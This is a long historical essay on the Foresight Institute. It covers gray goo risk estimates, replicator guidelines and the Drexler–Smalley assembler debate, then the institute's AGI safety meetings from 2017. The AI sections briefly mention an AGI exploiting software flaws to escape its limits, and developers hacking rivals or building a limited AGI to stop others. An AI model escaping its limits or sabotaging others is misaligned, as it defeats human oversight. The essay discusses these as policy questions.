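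Freitas also considered replicators that would not start by eating living things. "Gray plankton" would grow on the seabed, using carbon from methane and dissolved carbon dioxide, then invade the land. He estimated that sensors could detect its heat before it had consumed a billionth of the ocean's carbon. "Gray lichen" would grow on rock and live on sunlight. Even if it spread perfectly over all the land, it would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of living things.

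Freitas's figures for "gray dust" are much more worrying. These replicators would float in the air, build themselves from its carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and run on sunlight. The smallest workable design, which needs a graphite shield against ultraviolet light, would multiply fast enough to block out the sun in two days. An instrument that could detect a 1% drop in sunlight would give about three and a half hours' warning. Freitas thought that better dust monitors might detect the replicators at less than a hundred-millionth of their final mass, which would give about 14 hours' warning at the same growth rate.

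As a defence, he proposed a fleet of non-replicating flying machines that would drag fine nets through the air. A million sites, roughly one per town, would each launch 88 kilograms of them, and together they could sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. Somebody would have to build and distribute all 88,000 tons of equipment before the attack. The dust would replicate more slowly once it had blocked the sunlight that powered it, which would give the defenders a chance to catch up.

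An attacker could also let replicators multiply quietly and then switch them from copying to killing. Freitas thought defenders would have the advantage during the growth phase, because they could prepare in advance, would not need to reproduce, and could disable a machine with fewer resources than the attacker needed to build it. After the switch, only the advantage of preparation would remain in full. He estimated that checking each cell of every plant, animal and fungus about once a year would require 10^21 monitoring robots using 10 gigawatts of power, about 0.1% of what humanity then generated.

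In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), the computer scientist Hal Finney thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers into a vague debate, although he had several concerns about the paper. Another member of the same mailing list made a more damaging point in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. Even if Freitas was right about every detail, there might be no safe path to nanotechnology, because its first military uses would probably be better fighter aircraft and huge numbers of cheap nuclear weapons, and humanity would have to survive those before anyone could attack the biosphere.

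Joy objected that a shield would itself be dangerous, since it might attack the biosphere it was meant to protect. In version 6 of the guidelines, Jacobstein accepted the comparison with autoimmune disease but replied that animals are still better off with immune systems. But a species can survive the deaths of individuals whose immune systems fail, and there is only one biosphere. Jacobstein's proposal to add redundant layers of security is sensible, though nobody knew how to test them at full scale.

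### Self-regulation and insurance

The drafters wanted researchers to regulate themselves, as biologists had done with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). Biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued guidelines. Privately funded laboratories voluntarily submitted their experiments for review, and the NIH relaxed the rules as experience accumulated. The drafters took this as evidence that people can prepare for a risky technology without stopping it.

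Lewis pointed out that biologists in 1975 already had the technology and wanted to get on with their experiments, so they had a good reason to reassure the public. Nobody in 2000 had a self-replicating nanomachine or was waiting for permission to use one. The NIH also paid for much of the research it regulated, which gave it an influence over laboratories that the Foresight Institute lacked.

The guidelines were meant to create some incentives of their own. Joy suggested at the May 2000 session that developers should have to carry insurance, and version 3.7 proposes lower premiums for those that certify compliance. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more, which could work for a factory fire or a toxic leak.

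Insurance would work badly for the disaster that prompted the guidelines. An insurer with $10 billion cannot pay out more than that, so a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the biosphere would add at most $10,000 to a project's fair premium. Joy had already quoted a similar argument in a footnote to his essay. It came from David Forrest, who later reviewed drafts of the guidelines. Forrest had written that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so strict liability would in theory mean never developing nanotechnology.

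The drafters also wanted to restrict the means of developing molecular manufacturing to "responsible actors" who had agreed to the guidelines, and to put anyone who refused at a disadvantage in getting technology and customers. They did not say who would decide which actors were responsible. Six years later, Jacobstein acknowledged "obvious difficulties" in agreeing on this internationally. Rothblatt's alternative would settle who was in charge through a treaty giving one international organisation the exclusive right to produce replicators.

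### Would a ban leave the technology to the violators?

The drafters rejected a general ban for the same reason in all three versions. They argued that a 100% effective ban might remove the danger, but a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who evaded it. In 2000 they wrote that this "would" happen, and from 2004 that it "could".

The weaker wording is better, because the conclusion depends on how many groups can build the technology. If each capable group that tries has a 0.01% chance of evading the ban, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with 100 groups, almost 10% with 1,000, and 63% with 10,000. A ban could therefore work quite well while molecular manufacturing needed a large team and many years of effort, as Freitas expected the most dangerous replicators would, but less well as knowledge spread. Jacobstein noted that carbon is everywhere, so inspectors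 could not control the raw material as they do with nuclear weapons.

The argument also applies to the guidelines themselves. If 99.99% of developers followed them, the remaining 0.01% could still build whatever they liked. The argument alone therefore doesn't show that voluntary rules would be safer than a ban.

Freitas and Merkle supplied the missing reason. They argued that attempts to block research would fail and would mainly slow down responsible groups working on defences, leaving the world unprotected against anyone who broke the ban. This is a much better argument than the one about percentages, but it requires an effective defence to be possible. Joy thought that shields could not be ready in time and would be at least as dangerous as the weapons, so he could accept that some people would break a ban and still prefer to have one.

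Both sides used the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as evidence. Joy saw in it a decision by the United States to give up weapons that others could easily copy. Jacobstein said that some parties had violated it on a massive scale almost from the start. The Soviet Union did run a large secret programme after signing, so the treaty did not prevent development, but this does not show that the world would have been safer without it. Jacobstein also granted that agreements on nuclear weapons had partly worked.

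Two contributors to the guidelines, Freitas and Merkle, held a middle position. In 2000 Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological machines that forage and replicate on their own, while allowing computer simulations to continue. In 2004 he and Merkle wrote that the law should prohibit replicators that were not inherently safe. Violators could evade a narrow ban too, but it would burden responsible developers very little if they could manufacture without such replicators, as Drexler and Phoenix had argued, and defend against them with machines that did not replicate. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had argued in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) for ethical guidelines and oversight instead of relinquishment. He doubted that non-replicating machines could provide the defense, and later told Rothblatt that any immune system would itself have to replicate.

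### Who adopted the guidelines?

Zyvex became the guidelines' first corporate supporter in June 2000. Its chief executive, James Von Ehr, said that funding agencies should require a pledge to follow them before paying for advanced nanotechnology. The endorsement was not very independent, since Merkle and Freitas both worked for Zyvex and had helped draft the guidelines. Dyson thought the rules were perhaps "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them later.

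The guidelines came closest to official influence in 2003, when Peterson and Kurzweil testified to a House committee about a nanotechnology bill. Freitas and Merkle report that the guidelines helped shape an amendment to the bill. The amended version called for a study of whether the country needed safety standards for self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies, among other things. The House passed it by a large majority in May.

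Freitas and Merkle complained that the final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. That seems too gloomy, because *A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council review of the federal nanotechnology programme, includes the proceedings of a March 2005 workshop on the need for "standards, guidelines, and strategies" for responsible development. This wording is close to that of the House bill, although holding a workshop on whether guidelines are needed falls well short of adopting any.

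In version 6, Jacobstein wrote that the workshop participants had hoped to educate researchers and policymakers, and he believed they had done so. They had also hoped that organisations funding molecular nanotechnology would endorse and adopt the guidelines, but he wrote that "explicit discussion of long term risks and potential regulation of industry made acceptance difficult". His history of the drafts lists seminars, conferences, reviewers and a Senate roundtable, but no company, funder or government agency that had put the guidelines into practice.

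This was partly because nobody had built an assembler, so there was nothing to apply the guidelines to. Drexler's dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley had also left many people doubting that anyone could build one. The institute later helped write technical standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where the lack of an official definition of "nanotechnology" slowed progress. According to *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, the ISO had still not ratified one after three years of work.

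## Why did work on nanotechnology risk lose ground after 2000?

Work on the dangers of molecular nanotechnology lost ground mainly because governments funded research on small materials and devices instead, and "nanotechnology" came to mean that research. The scientists doing it were not building replicators, so they did not have to worry about them. The best known of these scientists, the chemist Richard Smalley, told the public that assemblers were impossible. No one proved him right, but the Foresight Institute itself turned towards nearer-term applications, and by 2009 one of its contributors thought that rules for replicators could wait.

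### A large programme for a different nanotechnology

In January 2000 President Bill Clinton called for a national effort in nanotechnology and warned that some of its goals might take twenty years or more. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) began that year to coordinate research across federal agencies. According to The Economist's *Small wonders*, the US government spent $1.6 billion on nanotechnology in 2004, making it the largest federally funded science initiative since the decision to put a man on the Moon.

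Most of the NNI's money went to materials science and nanoscale devices. The NNI defined nanotechnology by size, at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, so chemists, physicists and chip engineers could apply for funding for work they already knew how to do, without aiming for atomic precision or programmable machines. Jones (2011) argued in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* that nanotechnology was more a theme of science policy than a new scientific field. If so, Drexler's supporters missed out on the money without the agencies ever holding a scientific contest for it.

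The Foresight Institute had spent years popularizing the word "nanotechnology" but now had little say over its meaning. In January 2004, Christine Peterson told a California legislative committee that the original goal was "entirely absent" from a new state report on nanotechnology, according to a Foresight Institute (2004) press release. The institute accepted that some NNI projects would help bring about molecular nanotechnology, but complained that the initiative's leaders opposed "the very vision that inspired young scientists to enter the field".

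Congress still paid attention to risk. The New Atlantis noted that the nanotechnology act that became law on 3 December 2003 also committed the government to studies of ethical, legal and social questions. But companies were already selling nanomaterials and not assemblers, so most of the people who took up the subject after 2000 came to understand the risk of nanotechnology as the effect of tiny particles on lungs and rivers.

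### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. He had also spent years campaigning for a national research programme, and he believed that talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for it. In September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that self-replicating mechanical "nanobots" were impossible.

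Smalley first explained why an assembler would need to copy itself. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10^23 atoms. One assembler placing a billion atoms per second would take about 19 million years to put them together, and at Drexler's own figure of a million per second it would take 19 billion. Useful production would therefore need an enormous number of assemblers. Smalley then gave two reasons why even a single assembler would not work.

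He called the first the "fat fingers" problem. In a chemical reaction, the position of each atom affects its neighbours, so Smalley thought an assembler would need a separate manipulator to control each atom around the reaction site, perhaps five to fifteen in all. Manipulators are made of atoms too, so that many cannot fit into a space about a nanometre across. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom bonded to the manipulator strongly enough to be carried may not come off in the right place.

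Drexler and seven colleagues replied later that year through the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. They pointed out that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one and a single tool can hold the other, while existing bonds keep the remaining atoms in place. They agreed that stickiness would rule out some reactions, but said a designer could choose others in which the workpiece grips the new piece more tightly than the tool does. Their best example was the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell by joining amino acids in a specified order. Since the ribosome has neither problem, a basic law of physics can't be the cause of either one.

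This was a good answer to the objections as Smalley had first put them, and it had some experimental support. The National Research Council later cited work from 2000 in which Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues carried out every step of a simple organic reaction with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that moves a very sharp needle over a surface. One laboratory reaction is far from a factory, but the experiment worked without the extra "fingers" that Smalley had said would be needed to control the atoms.

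### The letters of December 2003

Drexler wrote Smalley an open letter in April 2003, accusing him of attacking a machine that nobody had proposed. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed it that December with three more letters. In the introduction to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) wrote that the question was whether such devices were "physically possible".

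Smalley now argued instead that an assembler without fingers would need something like an enzyme, a large molecule that surrounds the reactants and guides them until they combine correctly. Because enzymes work in water, he wrote, a machine that depended on them could make wood, flesh and bone but not steel or a crystal of silicon. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that he said had "eluded us for centuries".

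Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes and no roaming nanobots. Molecules in a liquid collide at random, and chemists rely on some reacting more readily than others. In Drexler's "machine-phase chemistry", conveyors would bring in reactive molecules and mechanical devices would hold them in position, so the wrong molecules would never meet. He thought carefully chosen reactions could then run a million times a second, about as reliably as the switches in a computer.

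Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but seldom the desired one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path and a robot arm controls only a few of their movements. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

Smalley's claim about water was the weakest part of his case. Ray Kurzweil, who sided with Drexler, cited experiments in which enzymes had worked in other liquids. In a letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusions but none would endorse this argument for them. Still, those enzymes came from living cells, and their working in other liquids does not show that a mechanical arm can do the same job in a vacuum.

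Smalley's point that only a short list of reactions would work is much stronger. Drexler did not need every reaction to work, but he needed enough of them to build the tools that would build the next tools. Whether enough exist depends on the details of each reaction, and Smalley and Drexler could not settle that by exchanging letters.

The dispute was also more about whether mechanically guided chemistry could build things at all than about runaway replication. As Freitas and Merkle observed, the fat and sticky fingers objections apply whether or not the machine copies itself. If Smalley was right, gray goo made of hard, dry machines was impossible, but so were nanofactories. His argument did not rule out artificial replicators made of proteins and living in water. He said only that they would have many vulnerabilities and limits, which is also true of bacteria.

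### The review that Drexler asked for

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review in both his letters, and the 2003 act led to a small one. Congress asked whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for making materials and devices. Taken literally, the question was easy, because molecules in freezing water assemble themselves into ice and manufacturers already relied on similar processes. The National Research Council's committee therefore also considered the harder question of whether anyone could manufacture complex systems with molecular precision.

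One difficulty is that simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes. If each joint between two parts has a one-in-a-million chance of being made wrong, an object with a million joints will come out perfect about 37% of the time, and one with ten million joints about once in 22,000 attempts. At that error rate, Drexler's billion-atom replicator would almost never come out perfect. Cells and factories check parts and discard bad ones, and Drexler planned to add spare components so that a machine could tolerate some faults.

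The National Research Council found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. The committee could not reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient the manufacturing he proposed would become. It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 writing about rockets for space travel, which were eventually built, and to later studies of space elevators, which have not been.

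The committee suggested funding researchers who could connect experiments to the theory. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* reasonably treated this as encouragement, though the committee had also written that Drexler's arguments did not yet amount to a research plan.

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, had meanwhile raised a better objection than the one about water. Drexler's supporters often cited living cells as proof that molecular machines work. Jones agreed that cells prove some powerful form of nanotechnology is possible, but pointed out that the machines in cells are floppy and depend on the constant jostling of the molecules around them. Cells therefore do not show that stiff gears and arms would work at the same scale. This objection leaves Drexler's designs unproved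 but does not show that they are impossible.

### How Drexler lost his standing

The exchange left the scientific question open but hurt Drexler's reputation. Smalley ended his last letter by describing a talk he had given to about 700 school students in Houston. He had read thirty of their essays, and nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. The accusation was easier to remember than an argument about reaction paths, though it had no bearing on the chemistry.

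*Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) treats the debate between Drexler and Smalley as part of a struggle over who could speak for nanotechnology, with funding and legislation at stake. Smalley had a Nobel Prize, a laboratory and the support of much of the field, while Drexler had a doctorate, a theoretical book and an advocacy group. The Stanford biophysicist Steven Block thought that Drexler and the futurists around the Foresight Institute had taken too much from science fiction, and that nanoscience had to escape the "giggle factor" to be taken seriously. In October 2004, Ed Regis reported in *Wired* that Drexler had ended up on the margins of the field he helped establish.

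Drexler has since complained that people rejected a caricature of swarming nanobots instead of his actual proposals. The complaint is fair about the 2003 debate, when he was defending stationary factories. But Drexler had himself described microscopic replicators eating the living world in 1986, before Smalley raised the danger, and his institute was still circulating rules for containing them at the time of the debate.

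### A new name, technical standards and a roadmap

In May 2005 the institute became the Foresight Nanotech Institute. According to Forman's *New insights for Foresight* (2005), its president, Scott Mize, had arrived the year before to help manage a move towards more immediate uses of nanotechnology. Mize said in the institute's *Foresight Nanotech Institute Adopts New Mission* (2005) that it had "largely succeeded" in educating people about nanotechnology's potential and would now concentrate on near- and medium-term applications.

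The institute set six challenges for nanotechnology, none of them about safety: clean energy, clean water, health and longevity, agriculture, information technology and the development of space. Mize promised that work on long-term risks would continue, and the last draft of the guidelines appeared the next year, but almost any nanotechnologist could support the new programme. That was largely its purpose, since Mize hoped for alliances with "broader and more diverse groups". Most accounts date the institute's return to its old name to June 2009, though archived copies of its website suggest that it had dropped "Nanotech" by that January.

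In July 2005 the institute also joined the American group that advises the International Organization for Standardization on nanotechnology. The international committee had working groups on terminology, measurement, materials, and health and safety. The institute's representative, David Forrest, began with measurement and later gave more time to terminology, according to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight's Standards Work for Molecular Nanosystems*. He pointed the committee to Drexler's definition of a nanosystem and tried to restore what he considered the original meanings of "top down" and "bottom up". The institute's members had reason to care about any new definition, because a broad definition of nanotechnology had already done the institute a great deal of harm.

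The largest project of these years was a technology roadmap, written with the research organisation Battelle. Peterson (2008) told members in *Nanotechnology Roadmap for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Now Available* that more than 70 people had worked on it over three years. Three national laboratories hosted meetings, and the steering committee included Fraser Stoddart, Nadrian Seeman and other leading chemists. The committee's membership shows that Drexler could still work with mainstream scientists when the subject was a series of practical steps. The members took part as individuals, so their involvement is not evidence that their employers believed in assemblers.

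Foresight Nanotech Institute and Battelle's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) describes two main approaches. One uses the tip of a scanning microscope to place atoms or molecules directly, which requires a steadier tip and control to within a tenth of a nanometre. The other relies on self-assembly. Chemists could already make DNA frameworks of about a million atoms, with many distinct binding sites. A protein built to fit one site attaches only there, so a designer can arrange many working parts at once. The contributors hoped to use the products of each stage to make better tools for the next.

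This plan was partly in line with Smalley's view, because much of the work would begin with biological molecules in water and move gradually to harder materials. The contributors presented it as a source of clean energy and new medicines. They were too optimistic about computer chips, predicting that keeping up with Moore's law, the regular shrinking of electronic components, would require atomic precision "probably in the next 15 years or less", or by about 2022.

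### Could the rules wait?

James Lewis, a biochemist who had contributed to the roadmap for the institute, gave the clearest argument for putting off rules on replicators. In *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, Lewis (2009) wrote that self-replicating molecular systems were "still decades away". Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, researchers planning experiments for the next ten years or so were not waiting for guidance on how to stop such machines from escaping.

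Lewis thought the proper comparison with Asilomar was the safety of nanomaterials, which were already on the market and had worried some researchers. He also considered accidental gray goo a distraction from larger problems. He asked how anyone would earn a living if machines could make all goods and artificial general intelligence could do the work of scientists and engineers.

He still suggested using nanomaterials to build habits of open discussion and sensible regulation, which people could later apply to more powerful technology. He also proposed studying 3D printers that make some of their own parts, since their owners might face small versions of the same problems. He expected agreement to take decades, much as it had with climate change, and doubted that serious discussion would begin until the technology was clearly coming.

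If agreement takes decades and most people will not begin until the technology is close, they will finish too late, which is a reason to start early. Defences are the clearest case. Freitas's plan against airborne replicators needed equipment in place before an attack, and Drexler warned that the surveillance used for such a defence could let governments suppress dissent. It would be better to agree on who controls such a system before fear leads anyone to build it.

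Rules written early can also be the wrong ones. In 1999 the institute began drafting its guidelines for machines that copied themselves, but by 2004 Drexler and Phoenix had concluded that manufacturers would not need such machines. Lewis was therefore probably right that detailed laboratory rules could wait. His argument is much weaker against cheap preparations that do not depend on a particular design, such as tracking progress, studying defences and keeping a few experts on the subject.

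### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

Lewis's estimate still held seventeen years later, when no laboratory was known to have built an assembler or a nanofactory. Ordinary nanotechnology had meanwhile become an established industry. The standards committee that the institute joined in 2005 was still working, and ANSI's *Building the Nano Standards Frontier* (2025) marked the committee's twentieth anniversary with an account of consumer electronics and medicine.

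Researchers made progress on both approaches in the roadmap. In 2004 a team in Australia covered a silicon surface with hydrogen, removed chosen hydrogen atoms with a microscope tip, and put single phosphorus atoms in the gaps. The technique later produced a transistor based on one atom, but it remains far too slow for mass production. The National Research Council calculated that if the smallest features on chips kept halving every five years, from 90 nanometres, they would reach the size of atoms in about 40 years, or the mid-2040s. Chipmakers now sell a "2-nanometre" generation, but that is only a trade name, and the narrowest wires on those chips are still dozens of atoms wide.

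Progress with proteins has been faster. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and AI has made such design much easier. This removes one obstacle identified in the roadmap, which called design software critical, but it does not supply the tools for building with stiff materials outside water. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Drexler's early work as impressive and some attacks on it as unfair, but warns that the engineering problems may be insurmountable.

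On this evidence, the danger seems to have been postponed more than disproved. Smalley did not show that assemblers were impossible, though nobody has shown that they are practical. An accident has also become less likely, because a manufacturer with a nanofactory would have little use for machines that could survive in the wild, but someone might still want them as weapons. The first warning might well come from one of the roadmap's goals, an artificial machine that assembles molecular chains as a ribosome does. If such a machine could also make its own parts, Lewis's reason for waiting would no longer hold.

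## How did AI safety enter its meetings and publications?

AI safety entered the Foresight Institute's programme mainly through annual meetings that Allison Duettmann began organising in 2017. Earlier leaders had written about AI, but these meetings brought staff from AI companies and safety groups together under the institute's name. The meetings first covered rivalry between governments and forecasts, and later computer security. In 2023 the institute added a more speculative subject, copying human brains into software.

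### Leaders with an interest in AI

J. Storrs Hall became president in February 2009, around the time the institute dropped "Nanotech" from its name. He had been a computer systems architect at Rutgers University and chief scientist of Nanorex, a nanotechnology company. In 2007 he published *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine*, a book on machine ethics. The institute's January 2010 conference covered both molecular manufacturing and AGI, but its regular meetings on AGI did not begin until seven years later.

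Christine Peterson had a tie to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies how people could lose control of advanced AI. She is usually described as an adviser, although her page in the team section of MIRI's website gives only her name and her position as founder of the Foresight Institute. The tie may have helped with invitations, since MIRI's Malo Bourgon attended all three AGI meetings.

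Julia Bossmann, president for part of the mid-2010s, wrote about AI for a wider audience. In a 2016 article for the World Economic Forum, she listed nine ethical issues, from unemployment to the control of machines more intelligent than people.

Duettmann joined in 2015 after studying philosophy and public policy at the London School of Economics, where she focused on AI safety. Steve Burgess signed the institute's 2018 appeal, *Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope*, as president, and Duettmann signed it as "Researcher & next President". She had therefore run two AGI meetings before she took charge, so the change began as her project while she was still a researcher.

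### Timelines and policy, 2017

The first meeting took place in San Francisco on 10 August 2017, because some researchers had begun to expect AGI sooner. The 22 participants included Peterson, Mark Miller, and people from Google Brain, OpenAI, MIRI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Participants' estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 0 to 80 years, as Duettmann (2017) reported in *Artificial General Intelligence*. The estimate of 0 was partly a matter of definition, because it included the view that civilisation is already a superintelligence. Many participants gave substantial weight to dates less than 25 years away, and the group took seriously the chance that AGI would arrive in 5 to 10 years (2022 to 2027).

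They explained the change by comparing AI with three other problems. A theory of quantum gravity requires an insight that could come at any time. Building a living cell from scratch requires no great insight but far more skill than anybody has. Quantum computers may require only steady improvement of existing methods. Researchers used to think AI combined the first two difficulties, but more of them had come to think it might resemble quantum computing.

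The participants disagreed about whether to build AGI quickly. One argument for doing so was that computers keep getting more powerful, so an AGI invented later might improve itself within days, before anyone could correct it. Another was that the world remains in danger for as long as any group might release an unsafe AGI. On this view, a careful group should quickly build a limited system that could stop the others, and accept the danger of switching it on.

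The second argument depends heavily on the numbers. If the background risk were 2% a year, it would reach about 50% after 35 years, and a single gamble with a 20% risk would look better. But the group taking the gamble would have to estimate its own chance of failure, and would have a strong motive to underestimate it. Eric Drexler's work on AI services supported the opposite policy. He argued that many separate services could do the work people wanted from an AGI, so they could postpone building one until they knew how to make it safe. Recommendations for when to build an AGI ranged from "as soon as possible" to "never".

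There was more agreement about computer security. Even an AGI with exactly the right goals would run on ordinary hardware and software. An attacker could reprogram it, a bug could change what it did, or it could exploit a flaw to escape its limits. Duettmann called security "an integral part of AGI safety". One suggested remedy was seL4, an operating system core with a mathematical proof of its security. Another was for the US National Security Agency to tell companies privately about the flaws it had found, then publish any still unfixed after a deadline.

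Some participants thought insecure computers could be useful because the leading AGI developer could sabotage a rival by hacking. That might remove the need to start a war, and it would give the developer time for safety work. Others replied that such an attack could destabilise the world. Participants also disagreed about whether one dominant developer would be safer than many. A clear leader could slow down without being overtaken, but it would hold a dangerous amount of power and might provoke the others.

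Several proposals for cooperation were weak. In one, countries would sign an automatic contract that published their national secrets if they broke an agreement on AGI. A hacker or a programming error could trigger the penalty, a problem the participants compared to that of a doomsday machine. The final, much milder advice to governments was to study near-term threats, encourage cooperation and give more money to AI safety organisations.

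The white paper discussed molecular machines as one of several technologies that AI might accelerate. Duettmann warned that a few people in a small laboratory might one day build dangerous ones. The white paper covered this danger in part of one subsection, although the institute had once written a set of guidelines about it.

### Great powers, 2018

For the next meeting, 72% of survey respondents chose coordination between the major powers as the topic. The participant list grew to 51 people, including some from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, and some of them joined remotely. Nobody on the list was from an organisation in mainland China, although much of the discussion was about China. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in *Artificial General Intelligence* that their mostly Western backgrounds limited the work.

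They argued that an AGI race would probably be harder to manage than the nuclear arms race or the space race. Few leaders want to use a nuclear weapon, but companies expect AI to make money. Enriching uranium takes large, distinctive plants that satellites can watch, while an outsider cannot easily tell dangerous AI research from useful research. They also expected that small groups would eventually be able to develop AI without expensive server farms.

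The last point no longer holds up well for the most advanced systems. Companies now train their leading models in data centres that cost billions of dollars and are easy to see from above. Inspectors could therefore locate and count much of the hardware, though they would still need to find out what it was being used for.

The contributors mainly recommended starting with practical problems where less was at stake, such as self-driving cars, so that countries would have working relationships before a crisis. They expected China to open fully autonomous driving zones about five years before the United States, which could then learn from the results. They also wanted informal contact between individual researchers, because governments move slowly and public meetings encourage hostile statements.

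The contributors also suggested presenting AI safety as a matter of security, since nobody wants to use a system that an attacker can take over. In China, the word "safety" might sound like an obstacle to efficiency, and at academic conferences it could sound vague. Calling the field security might have attracted more researchers, but the field might then neglect the problem that a perfectly secure system can still pursue the wrong goal.

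### Cooperation, 2019

The third meeting, on 20 June 2019, drew 53 people, including one from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The organisers wanted concrete projects this time. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, 2019) includes a separate list of next steps for most sessions.

Brian Tse of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI observed that Chinese and foreign developers had no standing arrangement for reducing AI risks together, and proposed an initiative to create one. Pindar Wong, who worked on smart contracts in Hong Kong, suggested that AI chips issue digital tokens as a record of the training they performed. A sudden jump in the number of tokens would warn other countries that somebody was close to AGI. The scheme would need chipmakers everywhere to take part, and a developer who wanted secrecy would look for chips that issued no tokens.

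Jeffrey Ladish led a session on nuclear war. AI could prevent false alarms by making missile-warning systems more reliable, but faster autonomous weapons would leave leaders less time to think. The group thought the greatest danger was uncertainty about what the weapons could do. A country might be tempted to strike first if it believed, even mistakenly, that a rival was close to AGI.

In another session, on publication, Peter Eckersley's group discussed releasing research in stages and having experts look for possible misuse beforehand. OpenAI had recently held back its full GPT-2 language model because people might use it to produce spam or fake news. The group also suggested that papers include a section on unintended consequences. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asked authors for a similar statement the following year, but the idea was circulating widely and the meeting may not have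 influenced that decision.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute reported on more than two dozen projects from an earlier conference in Puerto Rico. He found that money was a smaller problem than in most charitable work, and that the field had plenty of ideas and volunteers but lacked people able to lead the projects. The Foresight Institute's meetings had the same problem, as they produced long lists of proposals but left other organisations to carry out most of them.

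The meetings led to a book, *Artificial Superintelligence* (2020), which Duettmann edited with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It reprints a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*, and the institute lists it in Duettmann's biographies as *Superintelligence: Coordination & Strategy*. In their call for papers, Yampolskiy and Duettmann argued that cooperation could buy time for technical safety work, and that researchers could learn from earlier attempts to solve similar problems. The collection also includes papers on other subjects, such as David Manheim's on failures that occur only when several AI systems interact, and Soenke Ziesche and Yampolskiy's on the welfare of AI systems.

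### Existential hope

The institute combined this work on risk with a campaign for what it calls existential hope. The phrase comes from a paper by the Oxford philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, who wanted a counterpart to existential risk. They defined existential hope as the chance of an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. For example, a discovery that raised humanity's chance of a very good future from 50% to 90% would count as one, even if it hadn't yet improved anyone's life.

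Duettmann started a website, Existentialhope.com, in 2018, and the institute called existential hope the "guiding theme" of its work that year. It used the phrase more loosely than the philosophers did, to mean attractive futures that people could work towards. At the 2019 meeting, the institute announced a 100-page introduction for ambitious 20-year-olds, with chapters on nanotechnology, biotechnology, intelligence and space. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had encouraged the AI community to focus on risk, and the new book would offer goals instead.

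In February 2023 the institute held an Existential Hope Day alongside an effective altruism conference. In its invitation, it asked scientists and risk researchers to map both the dangers and the possibilities of new technologies. This resembles Drexler's original combination of promise and warning. It also has the same weakness, because people can't tell from an inspiring picture of the future which technology to delay.

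### From governance to security

After 2019 the institute moved its AI meetings from governance to computer security and cryptography. It dates the change to 2020 in a funding application, but the first workshop it lists on the new subject took place in October 2022. *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop* (Duettmann and King, 2022) reports on that workshop. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) covers a later one, held at the Internet Archive in San Francisco in July 2023.

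The institute's work on AI safety partly continued its work on nanotechnology risk. A recurring difficulty at the earlier meetings had been how to check that an agreement was being kept, and cryptography could in principle make this easier. Suppose two rival companies agree to test their models for a dangerous ability, but neither will show its model to the other. Each company could use cryptography to prove that a particular model had produced particular test results while keeping the model secret. The proof would not reveal a second, hidden model or show that the test was a good one.

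The announcement of the 2023 workshop, *Foresight Security, Cryptography AI Workshop*, lists Richard Ngo of OpenAI and Miller among the speakers. Miller's listed topic was "Computational Market Places", an idea he had been working on since his 1988 papers with Drexler. The organisers took the topics from *Gaming the Future*, a book by Miller, Peterson and Duettmann, who had discussed an early draft at the 2019 meeting.

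### Copying brains to make AI safe

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed functional copy of a brain as software. In May 2023 thirty researchers met near Oxford to discuss it as a safety strategy. Duettmann and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg chaired the meeting. The Foresight Institute reasoned in *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) that a copied human mind would share human values because it came from a human brain. If such minds existed before AGI did, they might make an unsafe AGI less dangerous.

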